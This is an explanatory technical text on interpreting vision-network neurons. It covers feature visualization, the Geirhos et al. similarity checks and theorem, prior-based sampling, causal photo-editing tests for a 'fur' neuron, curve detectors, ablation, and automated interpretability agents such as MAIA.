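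A neuron might have 100 inputs, 50 with a weight of +1 and 50 with a weight of −1. If a photograph of a furry dog switches on 30 of the positive inputs, but the background and the dog's collar switch on 20 of the negative ones, the activation is 10. Optimising a synthetic image can switch on all 50 positive inputs and none of the negative ones, which gives an activation of 50. If it also doubles the strength of each active input from 1 to 2, the activation is 100. The neuron replaces negative values with zero but doesn't itself limit positive ones, so the activation can rise further.

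Some of the gap may also come from how much of the frame the feature fills. In the earlier example, a small terrier produced an activation of 50 at ten of 196 positions, for a mean of about 2.6. An image that repeated the same patch of fur everywhere would have a mean of 50, about 20 times as high, though its maximum would be the same. The photographs with the highest mean activations probably fill more of the frame with the feature than the terrier does, so coverage should explain less of the gap for them. Comparing maximum activations as well as means would show how much of the gap coverage explains.

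A similar gap appears in models of the brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a network that predicts brain-scan responses to video. One target was the fusiform face area, a region that responds more to faces than to other things. The network predicted these responses:

| Image | Predicted response of the face area |
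|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The predicted response to the optimised image was about four times the predicted response to the photograph. This ratio is rough because only one photograph was tested. It also depends on the baseline, and is 3.6 when both responses are measured relative to the response to noise. All of these responses are a model's predictions, since nobody showed the images to a person in a scanner.

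The optimised images contained eyes, noses and jaws, so a stimulus far outside the natural range can still indicate the right category. But activation was a poor guide to which image to trust. A colour version reached 0.343, almost the same as the greyscale one, although it had an extra layer of fine texture that the two researchers regard as adversarial. The image with the clearest face also did not have the highest activation.

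One recommendation is to run the optimisation several times and choose representative images by eye. This is reasonable for a region already known to respond to faces. But when a neuron's function is unknown, someone who expects fur will probably choose the furriest image, so it is safer to show the images from every run.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

If a synthetic image of a cat activates the network's "cat" output for the same reasons as a photograph of a cat, the two images should activate similar neurons in earlier layers. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea as a sanity check on InceptionV1.

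They picked ten output categories at random and made ten synthetic images for each. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, excluding any that the network misclassified. At each of 138 layers and sub-layers, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar two images' activations were. This method ranks a layer's outputs from lowest to highest for each image, then correlates the two sets of ranks. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

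They made three comparisons: photographs of the same category with each other, photographs of different categories with each other, and synthetic images with photographs of the category they were meant to show. Comparing just the photographs of different categories in full would have taken about eighteen hundred years of computing, so they used a sample. They then rescaled the result for synthetic images:

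$$S = \frac{\rho_{\text{syn}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$, $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ and $\rho_{\text{syn}}$ are the average correlations for the three comparisons, in that order. A score of 1 means a synthetic cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them only as much as a photograph of an aeroplane does.

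The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity followed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues argue that a synthetic image should resemble photographs in the layers that respond to parts of objects, even though it may differ from them in simple features such as edges. They conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how the network processes photographs.

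The network may treat synthetic images differently only because they are unfamiliar. To test this, the researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer collection with the same categories as ImageNet, and from NINCO, which contains only things outside those categories. Pairs of photographs from the same category in these collections were still much more alike than synthetic images and photographs were, except in the last few layers. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic images could be further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

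That possibility weakens their conclusion more than they acknowledge. Any two photographs share features such as smooth areas and blurred backgrounds, which raise $\rho_{\text{diff}}$. Synthetic images lack these features, which lowers $\rho_{\text{syn}}$ whatever the image shows. A synthetic cat could therefore share many cat features with photographs and still score 0. A fourth comparison, between synthetic cats and photographs of aeroplanes, would help to settle this. If synthetic cats resembled photographs of cats more than photographs of aeroplanes, they would be capturing something about cats.

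The check also includes every output in a layer, up to 802,816 numbers, even those that have no influence on the "cat" output. Many of them measure the same feature at different positions, so an image that repeats a cat's eye across the frame will match poorly with a photograph that has two eyes near the centre. The low scores show that the network's overall activity differs greatly between the two kinds of image, but they are weaker evidence that the "cat" output responds for different reasons.

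A visualization can also score high and still suggest the wrong explanation. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs where every cow stands on grass. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows.

### Adapting the check to a fur neuron

Geirhos and colleagues' published result concerns the output categories in the last layer, which they chose because each unit there has a known meaning. The result does not carry over directly to mixed4a:143, which is in the middle of the network and has far fewer layers between it and the pixels. An image optimised for this neuron has to activate the mixed3b neurons that feed it, while an image optimised for "cat" can affect mixed3b in many other ways.

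A hidden neuron has no known category, and sorting photographs into "fur" and "no fur" would assume the hypothesis being tested. One can instead compare photographs that activate the neuron above the strict threshold, whatever they show, with photographs drawn at random. If the synthetic images resemble the strongly activating photographs about as much as those photographs resemble each other, they probably activate the neuron in a similar way. This comparison would be harder to interpret for a neuron with two facets, because its strongly activating photographs would not resemble each other much.

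It also makes sense to compare the neuron's inputs only where it responds, by recording them at the position with the highest activation in each image. This is easy for mixed4a:143 if it belongs to the 1 × 1 branch, because it then has just 480 inputs at each position, one for each channel of mixed3b after max pooling. The product $w_c h_c$ of a channel's weight and its activation is exactly how much channel $c$ raises or lowers the neuron's output before negative values are set to zero. Comparing these products is better than comparing the activations $h_c$ alone, because a channel with a weight near zero can differ greatly between two images with almost no effect on the neuron.

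Suppose channels for hair supply 75% of the positive contributions to the neuron's activation in photographs of sheepdogs. If they supply about 75% in the synthetic image too, the image exaggerates what the neuron responds to in the photographs, even if it activates the neuron ten times as strongly. If they supply only 10%, most of the response to the synthetic image comes from something else, and the fur in it may matter little.

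This leaves part of the problem unsolved in the previous layer, because a mixed3b channel that responds to hair in photographs might be responding to speckle in the synthetic image. Repeating the comparison for the few channels that contribute most would show whether this happens.

### What the highest point reveals about the rest of a function

A feature visualization approximates the input at which a neuron's activation is highest. How much does that reveal about the activation for other inputs? Consider two functions on the interval from 0 to 1:

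$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = x^{20}$$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both have their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so these points and values alone do not distinguish them. But at $x = 0.9$, $f$ is 0.9 and $g$ is about 0.12.

If $x$ measures how closely an image resembles the feature visualization, $f$ describes a neuron whose activation rises steadily with the resemblance. A neuron described by $g$ hardly responds until the resemblance is almost perfect, and passes half its maximum activation only at about $x = 0.97$. Photographs lie somewhere below $x = 1$, so neurons with the same feature visualization could respond strongly to photographs of fur or hardly at all.

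Geirhos and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They suppose that someone knows where a function has its minimum and maximum and what its values are at those two points, and uses some rule $D$ to predict the function everywhere else. Guessing the midpoint between the two values every time can never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for any rule and any function $f$ in certain classes, the same class contains another function $f'$ with the same extreme points and values, for which

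$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - D(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

No rule can guarantee a better result than the midpoint guess for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks trained to minimise their errors, or even functions that never change direction. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed bound on the error is a quarter of the range instead of half. A second theorem shows that in all of these classes no rule can reliably tell whether the value at a new point is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The only functions for which prediction is always possible are very simple ones, such as constants and straight lines in one variable.

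The proof constructs two functions that agree at both extreme points. One stays at the minimum until halfway between the points and then climbs, while the other reaches the maximum by halfway and stays there. Any single prediction for the halfway point is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. The first function is realistic, because a neuron that replaces negative values with zero behaves much like it.

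The argument also applies to a neuron's top dataset examples, because two neurons could agree on their ten strongest photographs and differ on all the others. Sampling photographs at every level of activation avoids this problem, at least for photographs, because it measures the values that one cannot infer under the theorem.

The theorem establishes that every function has a misleading counterpart, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open because answering it would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. They point out that their counterexamples are very simple, so a network could easily learn them. They also show that someone with access to a network can deliberately alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs barely changes.

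On the other hand, the theorem is about the largest error over all possible inputs, including patterns of static that no camera would produce. A rule that was right about every photograph but badly wrong about one such pattern would fail this standard, yet it would be enough to predict responses to fur. People in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did better than chance with synthetic images, so on average the images do help predict how InceptionV1's neurons respond. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorem, because a person's way of reading the images may suit some neurons and not others. They know of no way to tell in advance which neurons it suits, but testing on held-out photographs can show this afterwards.

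The researchers also found what they call very preliminary evidence that simpler neurons are safer to interpret. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started the optimisation from photographs that already activated the unit strongly and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from step to step. People found units easier to interpret when the direction changed less in the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The straightness of the whole path showed no such relationship (0.02, p = 0.86). If the first result held up, researchers could use these early changes in direction to decide which feature visualizations most need checking against photographs.

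### Keeping synthetic images closer to photographs

If the trouble is that synthetic images are too far from photographs, the obvious remedy is to bring them closer. Every method borrows something from photographs to do this:

| Method | What it borrows from photographs |
|---|---|
| The 2017 recipe | Typical correlations between colours, and the usual balance of coarse and fine detail |
| MACO (2023) | The average strength of each frequency, which it keeps fixed |
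| VITAL (2025) | Activation statistics of the patches that activate the neuron most |
| EnergyDPS (2026) | A diffusion model of whole images |

EnergyDPS is the method with which Zhou and colleagues draw samples from their distribution over images. They argue that maximising an activation has a fault that no penalty can fully repair. Adding a penalty $R$ to the objective is equivalent to looking for the single most probable image under

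$$\pi(I) \propto e^{\,s(I) - \lambda R(I)}$$

where $s$ is the activation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a space with many dimensions, the most probable point can be unlike almost everything one would draw at random. For a standard bell curve in 150,528 dimensions, as many as a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has numbers, the most probable point is the centre. Yet nearly all random draws lie about 388 units away from it. In the same way, the image with the best score may be nothing like the images that usually activate a neuron.

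EnergyDPS draws typical images instead. It starts from noise and repeats three steps:

1. The diffusion model estimates the clean image hidden in the current noisy one.
2. The program computes the activation for that estimate, and how each pixel of the noisy image would change it.
3. The program removes a little noise, as the diffusion model normally would, and nudges the image towards a higher activation.

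The researchers tested this on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, after tuning each method to produce activations similar to those of the top four photographs. People rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, although their activations were about equal, at 16.2 and 16.5 respectively.

EnergyDPS produced clearer images than MACO for the same features at about the same activation, probably because its diffusion model fills in the parts of the image that the activation leaves undetermined. Much of what these images show may therefore have little to do with the neuron.

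### When the dog comes from the prior

A model of what images normally look like is called a prior. In the distribution that Zhou and colleagues use, the prior $p$ affects how often two kinds of image, $A$ and $B$, appear:

$$\frac{q(A)}{q(B)} = \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}\; e^{\beta (s_A - s_B)}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the neuron's activations for the two kinds of image, which we assume are the same for every image of a kind. If both kinds activate the neuron equally, the last factor is 1 and only the prior matters. ImageNet has 120 categories of dogs and one of fur coats, all of roughly equal size. Suppose a neuron detects only fur, and so responds equally to every dog and every fur coat. A generator that had learned ImageNet's proportions would then produce about 120 dogs for each fur coat, however large $\beta$ was.

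Suppose dogs make up 12% of the prior, fur coats make up 0.1%, and nothing else is furry. If the activation makes every furry image 50 times as likely relative to the rest, dogs make up about 87% of the samples and fur coats about 0.7%. A viewer of 20 samples would see about 17 dogs and probably no fur coats, and would reasonably conclude that the neuron detects dogs.

The sampler works correctly, since its images show what typically activates the neuron. But dogs and fur occur together in these images, as they do in dataset examples, so it is hard to tell which one the neuron responds to. Drawing samples with $\beta = 0$ as well, and comparing how often each kind of image appears, partly corrects for this. In the example, the shares of dogs and fur coats both rise by a factor of about 7, which suggests that the neuron responds to what they have in common. But seeing enough fur coats would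 take thousands of samples.

Zhou and colleagues show that the content of an image can change a lot while the activation barely changes. They added a second objective, agreement with a fixed text description, and increased its influence across four images. The activations stayed between 16.1 and 17.7, but the images showed quite different things. They use this as an argument against steering with text, and it applies to priors as well.

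They also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking results and miss evidence that the model uses but that looks unnatural. Bladon and Bent raise the same concern about earlier brain studies, which used image generators to make optimised images look natural. A face in such an image may come from the generator instead of the brain region. Bladon and Bent used no such generator, so the facial features in their images are better evidence.

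For mixed4a:143, the weakly constrained images in *Feature Visualization* are therefore better evidence for claims about causes. Images made with a strong prior are more useful for ideas about what to look for in photographs. If an eye appears only when the prior is strong, we should treat it as a correlate until a test shows otherwise. A higher score on the layer-by-layer check would not remove this doubt, since a realistic image is likely to score well partly because it is realistic.

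### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When fur appears in the synthetic image but furry photographs don't activate the neuron as expected, the first thing to check is the measurement. The synthetic image should go through the same resizing, cropping and pixel scaling as the photographs, and then through the same copy of the network. If it no longer activates the neuron strongly, the procedure or the channel number is wrong. If it still does, four explanations remain, and more than one can be true.

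The hypothesis that the neuron detects fur may be wrong. Some photographs would then still activate it strongly, but they would share a property other than fur. If they show brushes, woven rugs and wheat fields, the neuron may detect thin parallel lines. Fur has these too, so the optimisation could have produced an image that looked furry to a person. Researchers can write a new hypothesis from some of these photographs and test it on others.

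An optimisation artefact is a detail that raises the activation without corresponding to anything in photographs. It tends to be fragile, so one can test for it by shifting the synthetic image a few pixels or blurring it slightly and measuring how far the activation falls. Some loss is normal, so the photographs need the same changes for comparison. If the furry photographs lose 10% of their activation and the synthetic image loses 70%, most of its response came from fine detail that viewers don't see as fur. The comparison of contributions from mixed3b provides a second check.

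The synthetic image may instead show the right feature at a strength that photographs never reach. Furry photographs then activate the neuron more than other photographs do, but much less than the synthetic image does. This gap is expected, since synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, and it is another reason to set the threshold for a "strong" response from photographs alone. Lowering the synthetic image's contrast in small steps shows how the activation falls as the feature weakens. It may decline steadily, like $f$ in the earlier example, or collapse suddenly, like $g$. If it collapses well before the contrast falls to that of ordinary fur, the neuron may be of little use for detecting fur in photographs.

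Finally, the feature may be missing from the photographs. If one photograph in 20,000 showed it, the validation set would contain 2.5 on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. The training set would contain about 64, so it makes sense to look there next. Fur in general is far too common in ImageNet to be missing, but hairs of a particular thickness or an unusual colour could be rare. Photographs taken from closer or further away are also worth trying.

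Bladon and Bent also made images for the parahippocampal place area, a brain region that responds to scenes and buildings. All five optimised images showed parallel straight lines. Because the runs agreed, the starting noise probably does not explain the lines. It is hard to tell whether they exaggerate the edges of buildings or whether the model learned to predict the region's response from straight lines alone. Bladon and Bent sensibly say only that the pattern is consistent. Testing the model on photographs of buildings, open landscapes and striped cloth would help settle this. If it predicted as strong a response to striped cloth as to buildings, and a weak response to landscapes, it would be relying on lines.

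| Explanation | Sign | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong hypothesis | Some photographs activate the neuron strongly, but they share a property other than fur | Write a new hypothesis from half of these photographs and test it on the other half |
| Optimisation artefact | A small shift or blur lowers the activation far more for the synthetic image than for photographs, or the runs disagree | Repeat with new starting noise and stronger transformations, then compare the contributions from mixed3b |
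| Stimulus beyond the natural range | Furry photographs activate the neuron more than others do, but far less than the synthetic image, and the same mixed3b channels contribute | Lower the synthetic image's contrast in steps and see whether the response declines steadily or collapses |
| Feature missing from the photographs | No photograph comes close to the synthetic image in either appearance or activation | Search the training set and a second collection, and try photographs at other scales |

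## Testing whether fur itself causes the response

Even if shaggy dogs activate mixed4a:143 far more than Weimaraners do, as the fur hypothesis predicts, the cause could be something other than fur. A sheepdog's hair hides its eyes, softens its outline and makes its head look round, and people may tend to photograph the two breeds in different places. Choosing photographs carefully removes only the differences the researcher thought of. Editing a photograph can change the coat while keeping the dog's pose, the light and the background the same.

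The quantity to measure is the change in activation for each photograph $i$:

$$\Delta_i = a(\text{edited}_i) - a(\text{original}_i)$$

Comparing each photograph with its edited version also makes the test more sensitive. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 1 both before and after the edit, and the two correlate at 0.8. With 100 photographs, the average change then has a standard error of 0.06, compared with 0.14 for the difference between two separate groups of 100. Separate groups would need 500 photographs each for the same precision.

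If the measure is the maximum over all positions, the edit has to change all of the fur. The small terrier in the earlier example produced an activation of 50 at ten positions. An edit that lowered nine of these to 0 would leave the maximum at 50, although the mean would fall from about 2.6 to about 0.3. Recording the neuron's output before the network replaces negative values with zero also helps, because two edits can both give an activation of 0 even when one lowered the output to just below zero and the other lowered it much further.

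### What each edit should do

The simplest edit is to paint over the hair and leave the eyes, nose and mouth visible. The paint should match the coat's average colour, because grey paint on a golden retriever would remove the colour along with the hair. It should also cover only the hair, because a 90-pixel square, like those in the 2021 study of people's predictions, can hide both an eye and the fur around it.

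The reverse test is to cover the eyes and snout. A fur neuron's activation should hardly change, while a head or snout detector's should fall sharply. Plain paint is a better first choice for the cover than fur from the dog's flank, which would add fur as well as remove the snout. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about explanations that swap one piece of content for another. The swap also deletes something, so it is hard to tell which change mattered. Covering only the eyes then helps to tell a head detector from a snout detector.

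Paint removes the coat's folds and shading along with the hair, while smoothing is more selective. The researcher blurs only the inside of the coat, leaving the dog's outline and facial features sharp, and increases the blur in steps. A light blur erases individual hairs while the dog still looks like a dog, so a fur neuron's activation should fall early. The colour hardly changes, so this is a good test of whether the neuron responds to brown surfaces in general.

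These edits test whether the neuron needs fur. To test whether fur is enough, one can cut a patch from a photograph of a dog's flank and fill a teapot's outline with it. The hairs should stay the same thickness in pixels, since the neuron may respond only to a certain range of thicknesses. A neuron that responded specifically to furry dogs would lose activation when either the fur or the face disappeared, and would respond only weakly to a furry teapot.

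Shuffling cuts the photograph into squares and rearranges them at random. Squares 56 pixels wide divide a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16 pieces. Each piece can still show plenty of hair, but a head that filled most of the frame is now in fragments. A snout may stay whole if it fits inside one square, so the size of the squares matters. For mixed4b:409, shuffling also tests whether the neuron responds to eyes, snout and fur in any arrangement. If the squares are large enough to keep each part whole and the activation stays high, the arrangement matters little.

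| Edit | Fur texture | Dog head | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all the hair, leave eyes, nose and mouth | large fall | partial fall | small fall |
| Cover the eyes and snout | little change | large fall | large fall |
| Cover only the eyes | little change | partial fall | little change |
| Smooth the coat, keep the outline | large fall | small fall | small fall |
| Put fur on a teapot | strong response | weak response | weak response |
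| Shuffle 56-pixel squares | small fall | large fall | small fall if the snout stays whole |

The researcher should define "large" and "small" in advance, for instance as more than half and less than a fifth of the original activation. A real neuron may not match any column exactly. The first visualization of mixed4a:143 contains eyes, which suggests that covering the eyes in a photograph would lower the neuron's activation somewhat. The edits would measure how much.

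### Checking that the editing isn't the cause

Every edit adds something to the photograph. Paint has sharp edges, shuffling creates seams, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may respond oddly to both. Each edit therefore needs a control that does the same kind of damage and leaves the supposed cause in place:

- For covering, put paint of the same shape, size and colour on the background.
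- For smoothing, blur an equal area of grass or carpet.
- For the furry teapot, fill the same outline with gravel or brick of similar contrast.
- For shuffling, shuffle a close-up that shows nothing but fur. It has no head to destroy, so any fall comes from the seams and the cut hairs.
- For software that redraws the whole image, request an irrelevant change, such as a different colour of sky.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 8.0 on an unaltered photograph, 1.5 with the hair painted over, and 7.2 with an equal area of background painted over. Painting over the hair lowers the activation by 6.5, but 0.8 of that may come from the paint, which leaves 5.7 for the hair. If painting over the background lowered the activation to 2.0 instead, the drop from painting over the hair would be weak evidence that the neuron responds to fur. Either the paint itself disturbs the neuron or something in the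 background activates it. A second kind of fill, such as a blurred copy of the surroundings, would help distinguish the two.

Sometimes covering a part will *raise* the activation. Hesse and colleagues define this case exactly. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0])$$

Here $x$ is the rest of the image and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present. A negative weight from an earlier neuron is enough for a concept to lower a neuron's activation, as long as something else activates the neuron. For example, the snouts of other breeds can lower a network's output for "Irish setter". If noses lowered a fur neuron's activation in the same way, painting over the snout would raise it, and a researcher who expected the activation only to fall might attribute the rise to the paint.

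Neither an ordinary feature visualization nor the top photographs would reveal such an effect, because both leave out whatever lowers the activation. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated this with a small hand-built network in which one output rises with left-to-right motion and falls with right-to-left motion. The strongest examples showed only the left-to-right effect. They propose reversing the optimisation to find images that push the neuron's output as far below zero as possible. For mixed4a:143, such an image would suggest which other parts of a photograph to cover.

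### Curve detectors as the model for this kind of test

The most thorough work of this kind on InceptionV1 is the 2020 study of its curve detectors. Besides sorting more than 800 images by hand, the researchers looked at images from the whole range of outputs of the neuron mixed3b:379, including those below zero. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Outputs near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative outputs came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred direction. The neuron's output therefore falls in an orderly way as an image departs from the preferred curve.

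Many of the photographs that activate this neuron most strongly show clocks. To test whether it detects clocks, the researchers calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to its response to a given photograph, and drew the result as an image. The curved parts of the photographs accounted for the response. The researchers could also see in these drawings faint curves that the person sorting the photographs had missed.

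In the next test, they rotated photographs that activated a curve neuron. Its activation followed a bell-shaped curve, peaking when the photographed curve faced one particular direction. As its activation faded, a neuron for the neighbouring direction became active. Together, the neurons respond to curves facing every direction.

The researchers drew their own stimuli so they could vary one property at a time. Simple drawings of curves raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset, and changes in colour or filling made little difference. They also tested the most similar alternative shape, an angle made from two straight lines. It activated the neurons most where it came closest to a curve in the preferred direction, and rounding off the corner in steps made the response stronger. But barely visible changes in direction or curvature could move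 the activation by several standard deviations, so a fur test should use several slightly different versions of each edit.

Sorting by activation level and tracing contributions to the previous layer can both be applied to fur with almost no change. If a photograph shows a sheepdog on a rug, the contributions at the most active position can show whether hair detectors in mixed3b account for the response. One could also adapt the series from angles to curves by starting with straight parallel stripes, then bending them, varying their thickness and letting them overlap until they look like hair. If plain stripes produced the full response, "fur" would be too narrow a label.

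Fur is harder to draw than a simple curve, which two numbers describe well. Nobody has a comparably short description of fur, and a drawing of fur, unlike a drawn curve, isn't the real thing and may lack whatever the neuron responds to. A strong response to drawn fur would support the hypothesis, but a weak one might only mean that the drawing was poor. Patches of real fur on other shapes, such as the teapot, avoid this problem.

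A neuron for fur in general should respond about equally however the photograph is rotated, whereas a curve detector's activation peaks at a particular orientation. Turning the photograph upside down is particularly useful because it leaves every hair intact, with no blurring or blank corners. This should reduce the activation of a neuron that detects upright heads but not that of a fur neuron, unless the fur neuron responds more strongly to hair that hangs down. Turning a close-up of a flank upside down can check for that exception.

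In the curve study, curve neurons respond slightly more when small lines stick out at right angles from the curve. The researchers call this combing, and one explanation they consider is that it lets the network use curve detectors to help detect fur. Covering the hair might therefore lower a curve neuron's activation too, so a drop isn't enough to show that a neuron is a fur detector. The results from the furry teapot and the control edits must also support that conclusion.

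The researchers first thought they could understand the curve neurons in a week, but they spent months on them.

### What researchers tested for dog heads

The feature visualization and dataset examples for their dog-head detector lead Olah and colleagues to believe that it responds whichever way the head faces. They suggest rendered 3D heads as a further test but report no result from it, and they say that such tests take a lot of effort for features this complex.

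Rendering would be worth the effort to test whether fur itself causes the response. A 3D model stores the shape of the head separately from its surface, so one could render the same head from the same angle with long hair, short hair, bare skin or brick. Photographs can't provide that comparison, and even careful editing only approximates it. Rendered images differ from photographs, so one could first check that an ordinary rendered dog activates the neuron about as strongly as a photographed one.

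For heads facing left and right, Olah and colleagues examined the weights instead. The circuit spans four layers and has two pathways that inhibit each other. This inhibition makes it behave somewhat like an "exclusive or", a rule that is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Where the pathways combine, the regions that excite the later neuron extend from the centre in different directions, so that snouts from both sides meet at the same point. Eyes, fur and snouts also influence the later head detectors through more direct routes.

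Edited photographs can test the predictions that follow from these weights. Flipping a photograph of a dog left to right should move the activity from one pathway to the other and leave the final neuron's activation about the same. A neuron that responded only to fur would also keep about the same activation, because the flip keeps all the fur, but there would be no reason to expect the activity to switch pathways.

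Olah reports a more direct test in his 2020 talk. When the neuron for right-facing heads with necks was removed, the network misclassified animals facing right. This links the neuron to how the network classifies a photograph, as well as to what activates it. Judging the size of the effect would require the error rates for left-facing and right-facing animals before and after the removal. Mirrored copies of the same photographs would be a good control. If the removal caused errors only when the animal faced right, general damage to the network could not explain them.

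### Whether the network uses the neuron to detect fur

The edits can show that fur activates mixed4a:143. The third claim, that the network uses the neuron as a fur detector, is about how this activation affects later layers.

The weights give a first indication. Some neurons in mixed4b receive the activation directly. Most receive it through an intermediate step with fewer channels, and the weights of both steps then have to be multiplied:

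$$W_k = \sum_b u_{k,b}\, v_b$$

Here $v_b$ is the weight from mixed4a:143 to the intermediate channel $b$, and $u_{k,b}$ is the weight from $b$ to neuron $k$ in mixed4b at a given position. Olah and colleagues calculate weights this way and note that doing so ignores a step where the network replaces negative values with zero. If the largest positive values of $W_k$ belong to neurons for dog heads, cats and furry bodies, that supports the claim. If they belong mostly to neurons for wicker and wheat, the network may use this response for fine texture of any kind. A large weight has little effect when the neuron is rarely active, so it makes sense to multiply $W_k$ by typical activations.

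The neuron's weights show only its possible influence, so the researcher removes the neuron to measure its effect on the network's final answer. This means setting its activation to zero at every position and recording how the score for each category changes. Which scores change is more informative than the total change. If the network uses the neuron for fur, removing it should lower the correct category's score for photographs of sheepdogs and Persian cats but barely affect the scores for Weimaraners and fire engines. If the scores for cars also fell, the neuron might have a second role. For comparison, the researcher removes other mixed4a neurons with similar average activations to see how much the scores change when any such neuron is removed.

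A small effect would not prove that the neuron is unused, because other neurons may also respond to fur and make up for its loss. The researcher can then remove several fur neurons together, or combine removal with an edit to the photograph. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoothing the coat lowers the score for "Old English sheepdog" from 0.80 to 0.30. The researcher runs the smoothed photograph again, but gives mixed4a:143 the activations it had for the original. If the score rises to 0.36, this neuron alone restores 12% of the lost score. The same replacement on a photograph with a covered background should restore almost nothing.

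### Automated experiments with generated and edited images

Masking hair by hand is slow, and recent systems automate much of the work. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses the vision-language model GPT-4V to write short programs that run experiments on a neuron. The programs can fetch the 15 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that activate the neuron most, generate images from a text description, or edit images from written instructions. GPT-4V receives the activations, with the most active regions of the images highlighted, then revises its list of hypotheses and plans the next experiment. For one neuron, it tested bow ties on a pet and on a child, which is similar to testing fur on a teapot.

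The researchers ran MAIA on 100 neurons in each of three networks. To score a description, another language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron and seven for neutral ones. DALL-E 3 generated the images. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of the neurons, and MILAN, an older system, described neurons from their top photographs alone. The table gives average activations in ResNet-152, for images that matched the description and for neutral ones:

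| Layers of ResNet-152 | Neurons | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10 | 7.23 / 3.38 | 7.28 / 3.53 | 7.83 / 3.16 |
| Group 1 | 15 | 0.82 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 0.46 / 0.64 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.02 / 0.90 | 0.83 / 0.95 |
| Group 3 | 25 | 1.28 / 0.72 | 1.28 / 0.70 | 2.59 / 0.58 |
| Group 4 | 30 | 5.41 / 2.04 | 7.10 / 1.74 | 7.89 / 1.99 |

MAIA's advantage over MILAN comes almost entirely from the last group. In the third group, whose activation maps are 14 × 14 like those of mixed4a, the two systems did equally well, so MAIA's extra experiments seem to have added little there. Human experts using MAIA's tools did better, although they described only about six neurons in that group. These results are a reason to be cautious about relying on an automated system to interpret a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1.

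People could also use MAIA's descriptions to predict activations. They read a description of a ResNet-152 neuron and tried to pick which of four sets of photographs activated it strongly, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They were right 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 66.0% with MILAN's and 85.5% with the experts'. But the other three sets were random photographs, so the description "dog" could have scored well for a fur neuron.

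Rott Shaham and colleagues also built 85 artificial neurons from an object detector so that they could compare descriptions with a known answer. One responds to fire or fur, and another responds to dogs only when a leash is present. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to an expert's in 53%. The detector can't recognise some simpler visual patterns, such as edges, so these neurons are better for testing descriptions of objects than of textures.

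The editing tool sometimes failed to remove an object, changed the wrong one, or altered too much of the image. The researchers therefore told MAIA to replace things instead of removing them, which brings back the problem of changing two things at once. MAIA also showed confirmation bias. In one case, it generated a single underwater image with a higher activation than any of the photographs and settled on an overly specific description without testing further. The researchers may have encouraged this by telling MAIA to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments, although a fall in activation after an edit is just as important for testing causes.

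In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on generated images of four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own kind of background, and tested it with the backgrounds switched. They asked MAIA which of the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer responded to a breed regardless of background, and it chose 22. A simple classifier that used only these 22 was right 83.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for the original network and an average of 70.5% for 22 neurons picked at random from the 50. MAIA's descriptions therefore identified neurons that were useful for recognising the breed itself, but the result doesn't show whether those neurons responded to coat, head or body.

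Later work has reused and extended the design. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with the newer model GPT-4o and reran it for about 10 neurons in ResNet-50 and 20 in a vision transformer because the first attempt produced no description. *AnyBottle* (2026) gives a version of MAIA 25 rounds of experiments and recommends one to three prompts or edits in each.

*LINE* searches for a neuron's label by generating new images, without editing them. In each of ten rounds, a language model proposes a concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept is scored by the neuron's average activation on those pictures. For ResNet-50, the final labels reached an AUC of 0.97 on a benchmark that also uses generated images. However, the neurons' activations had a correlation of only about 0.08 with another model's judgement of how well each image fitted the label. That was still higher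 than for the three competing methods, but it suggests that a label can pass an easy test with generated images and still predict little about a neuron's response across a dataset. As a separate check, *LINE* edits the labelled concept out of an image and measures how far the activation falls.

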